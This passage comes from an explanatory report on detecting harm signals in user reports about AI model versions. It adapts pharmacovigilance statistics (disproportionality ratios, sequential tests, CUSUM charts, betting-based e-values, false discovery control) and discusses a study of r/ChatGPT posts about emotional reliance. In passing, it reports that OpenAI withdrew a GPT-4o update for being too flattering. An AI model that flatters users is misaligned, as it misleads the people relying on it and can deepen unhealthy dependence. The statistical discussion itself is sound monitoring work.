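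DuMouchel's method has trouble with tables that contain many zeros. Some zeros arise because a pair cannot occur, such as a drug taken by mouth and a reaction at an injection site. An AI database would have similar gaps, since a text-only version cannot produce a harmful image. Tan and colleagues recommend checking for excess zeros before using the method. Newer methods allow for more than two groups of ratios. In simulations by the team that introduced several of them, the newer methods estimated the size of the ratios better but detected signals about as well. An investigator who mainly wants to know which reports to read therefore has little reason to prefer the more complicated models.

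### Dilution and masking

Shrinkage doesn't correct a large count that is misleading. Suppose the company raises B's price and 3,000 people use the report button to complain about it. B's total rises from 1,000 to 4,000 reports, while the number about H stays at 50. H now makes up 1.25% of B's reports, and the PRR falls from 2.25 to 0.56, although harm hasn't changed. The 95% interval is 0.41 to 0.77, so the complaints make B look safer than the other versions.

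This is called dilution, and the reverse can also happen. If developers fix a minor fault in B that caused 500 of its 950 other complaints, H makes up 10% of B's reports and the PRR doubles to 4.5, even though B still does H as often as before.

A company can remove complaints about price before it builds the table, because they are clearly unrelated to harm. Other exclusions are harder to justify. Posts about losing GPT-4o, for example, could also contain real complaints about GPT-5. A company that chooses its exclusions after seeing the ratios could produce almost any result it wants.

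Masking happens when reports about another version raise the expected count. Suppose the database also contains version C, which became notorious for H and has 1,000 reports, 600 of them about H. The versions other than B now have 10,000 reports, 800 of them about H, so H's share of their reports rises from 2.2% to 8% and B's PRR falls from 2.25 to 0.63. Removing all of C's reports restores B's signal.

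Masking can be severe in drug databases. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* studied reports of bone death and included 34 negative controls, drugs not expected to cause it. Their median ROR should have been near 1 but was 0.16. Bone drugs and HIV drugs involved in lawsuits accounted for 58% of all reports of the condition. Removing every report about those drugs raised the controls' median to 0.38, and also removing reports about steroids raised it to 0.44. Together, these removals corrected only about half of the masking on a logarithmic scale, and 88% of the controls still had an ROR below 1.

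Such cases may be unusual. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* says that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. *Risk of Bleeding Associated With Antidepressants* cites an earlier analysis of the same drugs in which leaving out reports about anticlotting medicines, an obvious cause of bleeding, barely changed the results.

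This problem is more likely in AI reports because a few products have most of the users. The ADHD study compared a small group of drugs, and one of them, methylphenidate, accounted for 51.3% of the reports. To check whether this had hidden a signal for methylphenidate, the researchers repeated the analysis against all children's reports in the database and still found no strong signal. An investigator of AI versions could run a similar check by leaving out the most-reported version and seeing which ratios change. As a more general remedy, *A stratification method based on clustering* proposes sorting reports into clusters by how common the drugs and reactions are, then calculating the IC within each cluster.

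Choosing which other versions to compare with also involves a trade-off. A version built into a mental-health app will have a large share of reports about suicide because of who uses it, just as diabetes drugs get reports of pancreatitis partly because diabetes itself raises the risk. Comparing the version only with those in similar apps would help, but if all mental-health versions give dangerous advice, none of them will stand out. For drugs, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses* gives the example of a cancer drug whose heart damage might be missed in a comparison with other cancer drugs. It recommends starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

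### Accuracy on known drug reactions

To measure accuracy, researchers need pairs of drugs and reactions for which they already know whether the drug causes the reaction. In *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, Khouri, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) used a reference set of 165 true pairs and 234 false ones, covering 181 drugs and four outcomes: kidney injury, liver injury, heart attack and gastrointestinal bleeding. They searched VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database, which then held over 21 million reports. They counted a signal when the ROR's 95% interval was above 1 and there were at least three reports.

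In the basic analysis, the ROR and the IC each found 64% of the true pairs. The ROR wrongly flagged 7.3% of the false pairs, and the IC wrongly flagged 6.8%. Changing which reports were used affected the ROR results much more than switching formulas did.

| Reports used | True pairs missed | False pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All reports naming the drug as a suspect | 35.7% | 7.3% |
| United States only | 36.4% | 6.8% |
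| Health professionals only | 43.0% | 5.9% |
| Serious cases only | 44.2% | 5.6% |
| Compared only with similar drugs | 52.1% | 16.6% |
| First five years after approval | 60% | 3.4% |
| Including drugs taken at the same time | 24.2% | 37.6% |

Restricting the comparison to similar drugs made both kinds of error more common. The row for the first five years is probably the most relevant to a new AI version. More than half of the pairs in that row had too few reports to calculate an ROR, so most true reactions went undetected. A popular chatbot can collect reports much faster than a new drug, but a version with few users could also have too few.

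About 60% of all pairs were a signal in some analyses but not in others. Only 37 of the 165 true pairs were signals in all seven ROR analyses, while 125 of the 234 false pairs were signals in none. A company could therefore choose an analysis that finds no signal for its product, and a critic could choose one that does. Khouri and colleagues recommend publishing the plan in advance and reporting several analyses. The number of analyses in which a pair is a signal also helps distinguish true pairs from false ones, since the median true pair was a signal in five of the seven and the median false pair in none. An AI company could likewise repeat its test on verified reports, on serious harms and on reports from one country.

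The error rates depend heavily on the database. *Performance of Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection Algorithms* (Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2013) used the same reference set to test methods on the FDA's reports. According to Khouri and colleagues, the methods performed worse overall on that database, perhaps because it had about 5 million reports and the outcomes were defined more narrowly.

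*Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* also found weak results in FDA reports from 2004 to 2009. It measured how often a method gives a randomly chosen true pair a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, which would be 50% for guessing. On 158 pairs from the reference set, the result was 61.5% for the IC and 60.2% for DuMouchel's measure. On 1,148 pairs from SIDER, a database of known side effects, the results were 67.4% and 66.2%. These results are too weak to justify withdrawing a product based on a ratio alone.

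Other comparisons have also found no clearly superior formula. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a study of several national, international and company databases in which no method was consistently best, and methods that found more true signals often raised more false ones. The share of signals that were true also fell as drugs got older. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, a European research consortium called PROTECT concluded that analysts could choose a statistic mainly for its convenience. Examining reports separately by age and country improved performance more than combining the groups into one adjusted ratio. A company comparing AI versions might similarly examine teenagers' reports separately, if it knows users' ages.

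The 7% false alarm rate is for a single comparison, so a search across many pairs will raise more false alarms. In the reference set, 41% of the pairs were true, far more than anyone should expect in a search for unknown harms.

### Use with AI systems

No published study appears to apply disproportionality analysis to reports about AI model versions, so its accuracy there is unknown. Dai and colleagues' method for demographic groups looks similar, but it needs usage figures. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses incident counts to infer what phase a type of incident is in, and describes a statistical model alone as inadequate for determining risk.

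The FDA already collects reports about AI medical devices, but none of the three study designs below tests whether one software version has an unusually large share of one kind of report. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines how well the FDA's reporting system works for the 950 or so AI devices the agency had authorised by August 2024. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* uses the reports to study recalls. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* is a plan to review American, British and Australian data, counting types of event and comparing their rates.

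Informal complaints could also supply the data. *Web-Based Signal Detection Using Medical Forums Data in France* applied five disproportionality measures to patients' forum posts from 2005 to 2015 and compared the signals with those in VigiBase. Someone could do the same with posts about chatbots, though they would first have to work out which version each post is about.

Comparing reports across versions requires consistent categories of harm. Drug-safety databases use a standard medical dictionary, so reports of the same reaction from different places usually get the same heading. Sidhu and colleagues say that AI incident analysis needs a common taxonomy before it can study whole populations of incidents, and they describe the field as still at an early stage. If one company files bad advice about epilepsy tablets under "medical" and another files it under "inaccurate answer", the difference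 between their ratios may come entirely from how they categorized the reports.

The calculation doesn't require access to confidential conversations. Tan and colleagues explain how to build the tables for drugs from the totals that VigiBase and the European database EudraVigilance publish. An AI company could publish the number of reports for each version and type of harm while keeping its usage figures and transcripts private. Outsiders could then calculate every ratio in this section except the rate ratio, which best measures how often users report harm.

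## How can reports be tested as they arrive without inflating false alarms?

A company that checks reports as they arrive needs a false alarm limit that covers all its checks together. The binomial test that compared version B's 250 reports with version A's 200 is valid for one check, at a time chosen beforehand. Waiting until then would expose more users to a harmful version, so the company will want to check every week or after every report.

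### Repeated looks

Suppose a company tests a version every week, using only that week's reports, and each test has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless version. A harmless version's chance of passing all 52 tests in a year is only 0.95⁵², or 7%, so it has a 93% chance of setting off at least one false alarm.

Checking the running total since launch also raises the probability of a false alarm, though by less. The total after two weeks includes the first week's reports, so the second check partly repeats the first. For a two-sided test on normally distributed data, two equally spaced checks raise the probability from 5% to 8.3%, compared with 9.8% for two independent tests. With 52 checks it is about 32%. It keeps rising slowly with more checks, and a company that never stopped checking would be certain to get a false alarm eventually.

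One remedy is to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among the 52 weeks. In the earlier example, where a harmless version draws ten reports a week, this raises the weekly threshold from 16 reports to 22. The chance of a false alarm in a whole year is then 3.6%. But a version that doubles the reports sets off the alarm in only 36% of weeks instead of 84%, and one that raises them by half sets it off in 5%.

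This remedy also misses evidence that builds up gradually. Counts of 18, 19 and 21 in three successive weeks would not trigger the alarm, even though a harmless version has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of drawing 58 or more reports in three weeks. A sequential test keeps the evidence from earlier weeks and sets its alarm level high enough to allow for the repeated checks.

### Wald's test

Abraham Wald developed the first widely used method, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), in 1945. It compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Suppose the company expects ten reports a week if version B is harmless and 20 if it is harmful. Each week it divides the probability of the observed count under the harmful hypothesis by its probability under the harmless one. For Poisson counts, a week with k reports gives a ratio of 2ᵏ × e⁻¹⁰. The company multiplies the weekly ratios together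 and stops when the product crosses one of two limits:

- upper limit = (1 − m) ÷ α
- lower limit = m ÷ (1 − α)

Here α is the accepted probability of a false alarm and m is the accepted probability of missing the harm. With α at 5% and m at 20%, the company raises an alarm if the product reaches 16 and clears the version if it falls to 0.21. The error rates are approximate because the product usually jumps past a limit instead of landing on it.

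A week with 16 reports, which set off the original weekly alarm, gives a ratio of about 3. Two such weeks raise the product to 9, and a third raises it to 26, past the upper limit. A week with 10 reports gives a ratio of 0.05, which would clear the version immediately.

The weakness of Wald's test is that the company must choose the size of the increase in advance. If version B draws 14 reports a week, 40% more than a harmless version, each typical week multiplies the product by 0.74. After six such weeks the test clears B, because 14 is closer to the number expected from a harmless version than to the number expected under the chosen increase. Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) warn in *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* that a badly chosen increase can delay a vaccine signal or cause the test to miss it.

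A company can also adjust the test for each case's starting risk. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* describes a medical version that updates the evidence after every patient and accounts for that patient's predicted probability of a bad outcome. A company with access to transcripts could expect more harm reports from conversations about suicide than from conversations about recipes. It would need to predict the rate of harm reports reliably for each kind of conversation, or the adjustment would add errors.

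### MaxSPRT and vaccine safety

The maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, estimates the increase from the data instead of fixing it beforehand. If the observed total O is above the expected total E, the evidence for Poisson counts is:

log-likelihood ratio = O × ln(O ÷ E) − (O − E)

If O is at or below E, the evidence is zero. After the same six weeks of 14 reports a week, O is 84 and E is 60, so the evidence is 4.3.

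Choosing the most favourable increase after seeing the data makes large values more common, so the test needs a limit that allows for this as well as for the repeated looks. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains how to find it by simulation:

1. Decide how many looks to make and how many reports to expect by each look.
2. Simulate perhaps a million histories of a harmless product.
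3. Record the highest evidence that each history reaches at any look.
4. Set the limit so that at most 5% of the histories exceed it.

If the limit is 4, MaxSPRT raises an alarm in the sixth week, when Wald's test would have cleared the version. The 5% false-alarm guarantee applies only to the planned looks, so a company that plans for a year and then keeps testing has no guarantee for the extra months.

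Other sequential methods set a schedule for "spending" the 5% over time, so a company could allow more of it in the first weeks after a release. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that such schedules usually assume that data already tested will not change. User reports often do change, because a reviewer may merge duplicates, reject a false report or add an injury reported late. The company would then continue the test from a total that was no longer correct.

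American vaccine researchers have used sequential tests for about two decades. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health-care organisations, checks medical records for reactions soon after vaccination. In 2005 it found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox increased the risk of seizures, and doctors switched to giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. The same year, VAERS received more reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a new meningitis vaccine, but the Datalink found no association.

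Gandhi and colleagues, all employees of the vaccine maker Pfizer, reviewed 18 vaccine studies published from 2018 to mid-2024 that used this kind of rapid monitoring. More than half tested weekly, and 11 used MaxSPRT or a variant. The method is also still used outside the United States. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly tests that compared disease rates after vaccination with earlier background rates.

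*Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* also provides some evidence from medicines. It describes a trial of MaxSPRT on six years of records from about eight million insured Americans. The method detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs used as negative controls. Two controls are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, because even a method that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless drugs would raise no alarm for either control about half the time.

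These successes don't transfer directly to user reports. The Datalink searches medical records, so it doesn't depend on patients deciding to complain, and it has a count of how many people received each vaccine. Vaccines also suit rapid testing because reactions usually occur within a known period after vaccination. A seizure a week after bad medical advice might fit this pattern, but gradual dependence on a chatbot would not.

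### Errors that more data cannot remove

A sequential test limits false alarms due to chance, but it still assumes that the expected number of reports is correct. This assumption failed in an early trial of Wald's test by the Datalink's researchers. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, they expected to find more seizures after an older whooping-cough vaccine than after its replacement, but seemed to find fewer. Recorded seizure rates had changed a lot over time, probably because the participating organisations had become better at collecting data.

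*Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* measured this kind of error with flu vaccinations from 2009 and 2010. It used 93 negative controls, which are conditions the vaccine should not affect, such as a bruised toe. In a comparison with the previous year, the estimated effects on these conditions varied far more than chance would explain and tended to be too high. Correcting for this systematic error changed the results more than correcting for repeated looks at the data did.

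The correction adds the spread of these errors to the ordinary statistical uncertainty. In the earlier comparison of version B's 250 reports with A's 200, the increase is 0.223 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.095. If unrelated complaints typically drift up or down by about 20% between releases (a standard deviation of 0.2 on the same scale), the combined uncertainty is √(0.095² + 0.2²), or 0.221. B's increase is then one standard deviation above zero instead of 2.4.

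Ten times as many reports would raise that figure only to 1.1, because the drift doesn't shrink as reports accumulate. The correction also assumes that B's error is the same general kind as the controls' errors.

### CUSUM charts and continuous services

Wald's test is designed to reach a decision and stop, which doesn't suit a service that may become harmful later. A version's servers or system prompt may change while its weights stay the same, as happened with Claude. If a company removed the lower limit and let the test run, 20 harmless weeks would build up so much evidence in the version's favour that, if reports doubled in week 21, it would take about 16 more weeks just to cancel that evidence.

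A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by keeping a score that never falls below zero. Each week the company adds the new count to the score and subtracts a reference value, resetting the score to zero if the result is negative. To detect a rise from 10 reports a week to 20, the reference value is 10 ÷ ln 2, or about 14.43, which is the count at which the ratio in Wald's test equals 1.

| Week | Reports | Score |
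|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 19 | 4.57 |
| 4 | 20 | 10.14 |

With an alarm threshold of 9, the chart raises an alarm in week 4. By then, the poor result in week 1 and any long harmless period before it no longer count. If reports double permanently, the chart typically takes about two weeks to raise an alarm.

A chart that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so engineers usually describe it by the average time between false alarms. For this chart the average is at least 2⁹, or 512 weeks (nearly ten years), while the simple weekly threshold of 16 gives a false alarm about every 20 weeks. A false alarm could still come much sooner than the average. If the risk is roughly the same each week, there is about a 10% chance of one in the first year.

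For a release, it is better to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, because the company only needs to decide whether this version is worse than the last, and a false alarm may lead it to withdraw the version. It can accept a 5% chance of that mistake over the version's whole life. For a chatbot service that runs indefinitely, it is better to set an average time between false alarms, because harm could begin at any time and the company needs to notice it soon afterwards. The company could use both, with a release test for each new version and a CUSUM chart for the service as a whole.

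### Evidence as a bet

An e-value measures evidence as the winnings from a bet against the null hypothesis. The bettor starts with 1 unit and bets on each report before seeing it. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the bettor holds at most 1 unit on average. A large win is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

Suppose version B handles 20% of conversations. If it is no more harmful than the other versions, and its users are equally ready to report, about 20% of harm reports should concern B. The test bets that the share is really 40%. A report about B multiplies the evidence by 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2, and a report about another version multiplies it by 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. If the true share is 20%, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

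0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1

If the first five reports concern B, B, another version, B and another version, the evidence goes from 1 to 2, 4, 3, 6 and 4.5. The company raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 20, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 20, or 5%.

If B really accounts for 40% of reports, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.4 × ln 2 + 0.6 × ln 0.75 = 0.105 per report. The test raises an alarm when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or 3.0, which takes roughly 29 reports. The number varies considerably with the order in which the reports arrive.

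Ville's inequality justifies the level of 20. It implies that a bettor who starts with 1 unit, plays only fair or unfavourable games and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the chance were 10%, the bettor could stop on reaching 20 and would hold at least 2 units on average, but such games can't raise the average above the starting 1 unit. The bound holds even if the bettor looks after every bet and stops at any time, so the company can check after every report without exceeding its false-alarm limit. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid.

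This test is Wald's method without the lower limit, so choosing which share to bet on is just as difficult. If B's true share is 30%, a bet on 40% takes about 456 reports to reach the alarm threshold at its average growth rate, compared with about 106 for a bet on 30%. If the true share is below about 29%, the bet on 40% loses over time, even if B's share is still above the expected 20%.

The company can split its stake, betting half on a true share of 30% and half on 40%. The half that does better has to grow to 40 times its original size for the total to reach 20. That takes about 35 reports if the true share is 40%, six more than the single bet, but only about 131 if it is 30%. The false alarm limit stays at 5% because a combination of fair bets is also fair.

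The guarantee fails if reports don't meet the test's assumptions. If one user sends the same complaint about B five times, the evidence reaches 32 and sets off the alarm. B's share of usage must also be up to date. If B's share grows from 20% to 50% during a rollout but the company still bets against 20%, a harmless B will receive half the reports and trigger an alarm after about 15 reports in total. The company can prevent this by recalculating the multipliers from current usage before each bet.

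### The vaccine and mortgage experiments

Dai and colleagues used a betting test and two more conventional tests in their 2025 work on finding groups that a system harms disproportionately. These sequential tests determine whether there is enough evidence that a group is overrepresented among reports. If there is, the propositions described earlier can be used to turn that overrepresentation into a statement about harm.

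The procedure runs a separate test for each group and updates every test after each report. Each test's null hypothesis is that the group's share of reports is no more than its share of the population times a factor the investigator chooses. To limit the chance of any false alarm to 10%, the procedure divides the 10% equally among the groups.

Both conventional tests are sequential Z-tests. They compare the number of reports from a group with the highest number the null hypothesis allows, plus a margin for chance and repeated testing. The finite-sample version uses a margin large enough to guarantee the error limit at any time. The asymptotic version uses a smaller margin based on the expected variance, but its guarantee is only approximate and becomes more accurate as reports accumulate.

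In the example where B should have 20% of the reports, a single ordinary 5% test after 100 reports would raise an alarm if 28 or more were about B. The paper's formula for repeated looks, with a single group and a 5% limit, gives a threshold of 36 for the asymptotic test and 40 for the finite-sample test.

The betting test sets the size of each bet based on earlier reports. Bets start at zero and grow when the group keeps appearing more often than the null hypothesis allows. If the group's allowed share is 20%, the largest permitted bet multiplies the evidence by 1.8 when a report comes from the group and by 0.8 when it does not.

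Dai and colleagues first tried the method on VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. They divided people by age and sex into 29 groups, set the factor at 2 and limited the chance of any false alarm to 10%, so the betting test required evidence of 290 for each group. The public data gave vaccination counts by age and by sex but not by both together, so they combined the separate figures to estimate the number vaccinated in each group.

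All three tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The table gives the number of reports received, with the date in 2021.

| Group and factor | Asymptotic Z-test | Finite-sample Z-test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men 18–29, factor 2 | 34 (22 February) | 69 (28 March) | 61 (23 March) |
| Men 18–29, factor 3 | 70 (30 March) | 111 (20 April) | 80 (5 April) |
| Boys 12–17, factor 2 | 256 (10 May) | 530 (30 May) | 241 (8 May) |

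Vaccines were authorised for ages 12 to 15 only in May, so the later date for boys doesn't mean that the tests were slow. The asymptotic test was the fastest for young men, but it needed a rule blocking any alarm before the 25th report, so that chance variation in the earliest reports would not set it off.

The order of the reports also mattered. Dai and colleagues shuffled them 100 times. By the 100th report, the asymptotic test had flagged some group in every shuffle, the betting test in about 80 and the finite-sample test in about 20. In the true order, the finite-sample test flagged a group after 69 reports. It may have done so sooner because few teenagers could be vaccinated at first, so young men made up more of the early reports.

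The experiment's main weakness is that Dai and colleagues chose to test for myocarditis in hindsight, because researchers already knew that the vaccines could cause it, especially in young men. They suggest that case studies in early 2021 could have led an administrator to the same choice. Otherwise the administrator would have had to watch many conditions at once, which requires stronger evidence for each. The result therefore shows how quickly the tests could have confirmed a suspicion, but gives little evidence of how quickly they would have discovered an unexpected harm.

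The mortgage experiment was harder. It used the 115 groups and simulated reports described earlier, so the researchers knew the true relative risk of each group. The next table gives the average number of reports before the first alarm when everyone who is refused a loan files a report.

| Factor | Asymptotic Z-test | Finite-sample Z-test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 69 | 1,546 | 519 |
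| 1.4 | 163 | 3,214 | 1,073 |
| 1.6 | 586 | 7,410 | 2,714 |
| 1.8 | 2,703 | 29,751 | 9,977 |

Small increases in the factor greatly lengthen the wait for an alarm, because they move the test's limit closer to the group's actual overrepresentation and make the two harder to distinguish. At a factor of 1.8, the finite-sample test raised an alarm within 40,000 reports in only 76 of 100 trials. When the financially healthiest applicants were the most likely to report, it did not raise an alarm within 40,000 reports in any trial.

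The asymptotic test's faster alarms were less trustworthy. At a factor of 1.6, with the financially weakest applicants most likely to report, it flagged its first group after 271 reports, but that group had an average relative risk of only 1.05, so the system harmed it hardly more than average. The betting test took 1,688 reports, but its first group had an average relative risk of 1.71. Dai and colleagues reasonably prefer the betting test for this kind of problem. They also recommend starting with a low factor and repeating the test with higher ones, which doesn't invalidate the error limit.

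Dai and colleagues also suggest defining a group as everyone who received one batch of a medicine, to find out whether that batch was badly made. A model version could replace the batch, under the conditions described earlier for replacing groups with versions.

### PuLSE and posts about ChatGPT

PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation) applies betting tests to social media posts about an AI product. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai and colleagues replayed 137,154 posts from December 2022 to November 2025 in chronological order to see when the method would have raised an alert. They also built a website that updates the analysis daily.

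PuLSE uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns recurring features from the text, instead of starting with a fixed list of harms. A language model then describes each feature in words. For the monitoring experiment, the network learned 64 features, beginning with the posts from the first 16 weeks. Some features described topics, such as using ChatGPT as a therapist, while others described aspects of language. PuLSE then runs two kinds of test, both with an error limit of 10%.

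The accuracy test checks whether the features still describe new posts well. It raises an alert when there is enough evidence that the average error on new posts is more than 5% above the original error, and the network then learns a new set of features. This happened three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. Features usually fit new posts slightly worse than the posts they were learned from, so part of the 5% margin has to cover that difference.

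The accuracy test is guaranteed to keep its false discovery rate, the expected share of its alerts that are unnecessary, at or below 10% however long monitoring continues. To achieve this, the first test raises an alert only when its evidence reaches about 106, and this threshold rises slowly with each new set of features.

The feature tests check whether a chosen feature has become more common than 1.05 times its past average. They guarantee at most a 10% chance of any false alert among the monitored features, counted from the last change to the list of features. PuLSE also lets an administrator restart the tests when a model is released. Each restart brings a new 10% allowance, so 12 independent restarts would give a 72% chance of at least one false alert if each used its full allowance. An administrator who wants one limit for the whole period would have to divide it among the restarts.

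The most important alert concerned people who relied on ChatGPT as a therapist or confidant. It came on 20 October 2024 when this was the only feature tested, on 29 October when it was one of three, and on 17 December when it was one of all 64. The appendix also gives alerts for other features that seemed related to emotional use.

| Feature | Test begins | Alert if tested alone | Alert if one of ten |
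|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | 24 April 2024 | 20 October 2024 | 14 November 2024 |
| Gratitude towards ChatGPT | 23 September 2023 | 25 October 2024 | 29 November 2024 |
| Medical and psychological advice | 23 September 2023 | 19 December 2024 | 21 April 2025 |
| AI consciousness and sentience | 23 September 2023 | 1 February 2025 | 25 March 2025 |
| Spirituality and metaphysics | 24 April 2024 | 8 March 2025 | 4 May 2025 |

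The alert depended heavily on which features the network had learned. The first set already included a feature about therapy, but tests of that feature never raised an alert, even when it was the only one monitored. Dai and colleagues think it didn't describe later posts about therapy well enough. The second set would have raised an alert about gratitude, but few people at the time would have considered gratitude a sign of possible harm. The researchers chose the therapy feature by hand, knowing what had happened later, so this experiment also benefited from hindsight.

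The October alert came about six months before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for being too flattering, but its lead over public knowledge was shorter. OpenAI had named emotional reliance as a possible risk in its GPT-4o safety document in August 2024, and the *Washington Post* covered AI therapy on 25 October. Still, PuLSE would have provided a measured trend when most coverage consisted of personal stories.

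The alert shows that posts about emotional reliance had become more common, but not that GPT-4o had harmed anyone. Many of the posts were favourable, and about 20% of the posts that discussed therapy but not companionship told personal stories about ChatGPT's positive impact. Some users may have been harmed without knowing it, and others may have had useful support. A company would have to read the conversations or follow the users over time to find out.

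The measure is also a share of posts on one Reddit forum. As ChatGPT became familiar, people posted less about programming and homework, which could increase the share of posts about therapy even if the number of therapy posts stayed the same. Dai and colleagues say the overall volume of posts doesn't follow the trends they found, which is somewhat reassuring. But changes in how willing people were to discuss therapy in public could also affect the count, and an alert becomes possible once a feature's share rises by just over 5%.

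The connection with GPT-4o is weaker still. In a separate analysis of the whole period, Dai and colleagues found that posts about therapy and companionship began to increase faster around 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released the model. But the analysis allowed the trend to change only at 12 major OpenAI releases, so it could not have placed the change on any other date. ChatGPT's memory feature had also arrived in April 2024. Dai and colleagues say they are not making formal causal claims.

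The sequential test can't resolve the question either. The therapy alert came on 20 October whether the test began on 24 April, before GPT-4o was public, or on the day of its release. The date of an alert marks when enough evidence had accumulated, which may be months after the change that caused it.

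## How many alarms are false when many versions and harms are tested at once?

A search across many versions and many kinds of harm can produce mostly false alarms, even if each test is fairly reliable. Suppose a company tests 20 versions for 50 kinds of harm, which makes 1,000 pairs of a version and a harm. In 10 of these pairs, the version really is more harmful than its comparison. Each test has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless pair and 80% power, so on average:

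- the 10 harmful pairs produce 10 × 0.8 = 8 true alarms
- the 990 harmless pairs produce 990 × 0.05 = 49.5 false alarms

Only 8 of the 57.5 alarms, or about 14%, are true. This share depends heavily on how common harm is. It would be 64% if 100 of the pairs were harmful and less than 2% if only one were.

The same arithmetic applies to the drug study described earlier, in which the reporting odds ratio flagged 64% of the true pairs and 7.3% of the false ones. About 86% of its signals were true, but 41% of the pairs in that reference set were true. In a search where 1% of pairs are true, about 8% of the same test's signals would be true.

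Vaccine monitoring has produced a similar share of false alarms. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the Vaccine Safety Datalink investigated ten signals over three years. One led to a change in national vaccine policy, and the other nine had causes unrelated to safety. Ten signals are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

For many published drug signals, nobody knows whether they were false. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* searched for follow-up research on 56 suspected reactions. It found no study that confirmed any of them and one study that found no association.

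### Two limits on false alarms

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the tests. In the example, it is practically 100%. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, with the share counted as zero when there are no alarms.

The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate by dividing the accepted error equally among the tests. With ten tests and a limit of 10%, each test raises an alarm only if its p-value is 0.01 or less. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

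The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a threshold, which is its rank times the limit, divided by the number of tests.
3. Find the highest-ranked p-value that is no larger than its own threshold.
4. Raise an alarm for that test and for every test with a smaller p-value.

The table applies both methods to the same ten p-values, with a limit of 10%.

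| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 6–10 | All above 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.06 to 0.10 |

Bonferroni raises two alarms and Benjamini–Hochberg raises five. With Bonferroni, the chance that the list of two contains any false alarm is at most 10%. With Benjamini–Hochberg, at most 10% of the alarms are false on average over many such searches, but this list of five could contain no false alarms or several. The 10% limit also applies only to the whole list, so if the company acts on just the two alarms about suicide, a much larger share of those could be false.

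A limit on the false discovery rate suits a list of suspicions that staff will investigate. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, recommend it for this kind of screening. A limit on the family-wise error rate makes more sense if one false alarm could do serious damage, for example by making the company withdraw a good version.

With either correction, the company would miss most of the harmful pairs in the 1,000-pair example. Bonferroni with a 10% limit tests each pair at 0.01%. If the test statistics are normally distributed, power falls from 80% to about 11%, so the company would find about one of its ten harmful pairs. Benjamini–Hochberg does only slightly better, because its thresholds loosen only when there are many small p-values. The company would need about 3.4 times as many reports to restore 80% power under Bonferroni.

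### Waiting for more reports

A sequential test can wait for those extra reports, whereas a test on a fixed set of reports simply misses the harm. The betting test described earlier takes about 29 reports to reach its alarm level of 20 if version B accounts for 40% of harm reports instead of the expected 20%. If the company tests 100 hypotheses, Bonferroni raises the alarm level to 2,000. The logarithm of the evidence still grows by an average of 0.1047 per report, so the alarm takes about:

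ln 2,000 ÷ 0.1047 = 73 reports

Testing a hundred times as many hypotheses therefore requires only two and a half times as many reports. With 1,000 hypotheses, raising an alarm takes about 95 reports.

The delay still exposes users to harm. Of the 44 extra reports, about 18 concern B. If people report 5% of harms and make no false reports, B causes about 350 more harms before the alarm. About 220 of them would not have happened if B were only as harmful as the other versions.

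A smaller increase in harm means a longer delay. If B's true share is 30% and the test bets on 30%, correcting for 100 hypotheses raises the wait from about 106 reports to 270.

Dai and colleagues ran their three tests on the VAERS myocarditis reports with and without a correction for testing 29 groups. The corrected tests took longer to raise an alarm, but the difference was relatively minor and varied between tests. In their study of r/ChatGPT, the correction typically moved alerts by a few weeks when a feature described the posts well. How well the feature described the posts and how strong the trend was mattered more than the correction. Both studies chose their trends in hindsight, so the trends they tested were strong.

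### New versions keep arriving

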